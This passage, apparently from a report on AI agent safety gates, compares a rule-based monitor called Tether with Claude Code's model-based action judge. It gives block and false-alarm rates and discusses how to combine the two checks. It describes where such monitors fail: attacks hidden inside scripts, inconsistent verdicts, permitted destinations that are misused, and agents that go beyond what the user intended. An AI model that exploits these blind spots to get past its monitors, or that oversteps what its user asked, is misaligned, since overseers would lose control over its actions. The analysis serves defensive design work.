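A gate can also use a language model to judge whether an action looks acceptable. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users grew tired of the prompts and stopped reading them, and that a sandbox must be reconfigured for each new capability. The company therefore had a model check the actions. Its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the model is meant to block actions that are irreversible,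 destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

By Anthropic's own figures, which Backslash Security repeats, the judge wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of real "overeager" ones, in which the agent goes beyond what the user intended. Tether's developers ran an open-source version of the judge, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the same runs as their own system:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
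|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Model judge with its usual instructions | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Model judge that also receives Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether for the same reasons that Tether's perfect score needs discounting, but it still shows a real weakness in the judge. Even when given the written policy, the judge sometimes let the agent contact addresses that the policy didn't allow. It also gave different verdicts when it judged the same run more than once. A rule gives the same verdict every time, and if it wrongly lets something through, an engineer can find the faulty condition and correct it.

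The judge also missed attacks inside scripts. Like a text-matching rule, it examines the command, which doesn't show everything the script will do. A judge that read Tether's record of what the script did might catch some of these attacks.

The judge's advantage is that it can interpret content. If an agent with permission to edit a program's source code inserts a flaw, no rule about data flow can block the edit, because the file, tool and destination are all permitted. Tether's developers estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require a person or model to read the content. A judge can also take account of what the user asked for. Deleting 200 old log files is reasonable after "free up some disk space" but alarming after "fix the spelling on the home page", and an author would struggle to write a rule for every such request.

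### Combining rules and a judge

A natural way to combine rules with a judge is to have the rules block whatever their writers can define and have the judge examine the rest. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. The judge must be able to block further actions but never allow one that a rule has blocked. Otherwise, anyone who misleads the judge can get around the rule, and a proof about what the rule blocks no longer guarantees that those actions are stopped.

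The benefit of adding a judge is plausible but largely unmeasured. In the runs that Tether's developers compared, Tether had already stopped every attack, so the judge could not stop any more. A judge should be most useful in runs that require reading, but the developers report no results for the judge on those runs.

The two checks are also not fully independent, since both can miss the same attack if they rely on the same misleading description of a tool. Using both can also block more harmless runs than using either alone. Tether blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs and the judge with Tether's policy blocked 55, so together they would have blocked between 74 and 129, or 4.7% to 8.1%.

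Even the lower rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, a monitor with a 4.7% false-alarm rate stops about 47 harmless runs for every attack. If a person has to review each one, the approval fatigue that led Anthropic to introduce a judge could return. A gate can reduce interruptions by explaining each refusal to the agent and letting it try again, as FORGE does, but this also gives an agent with bad instructions another try.
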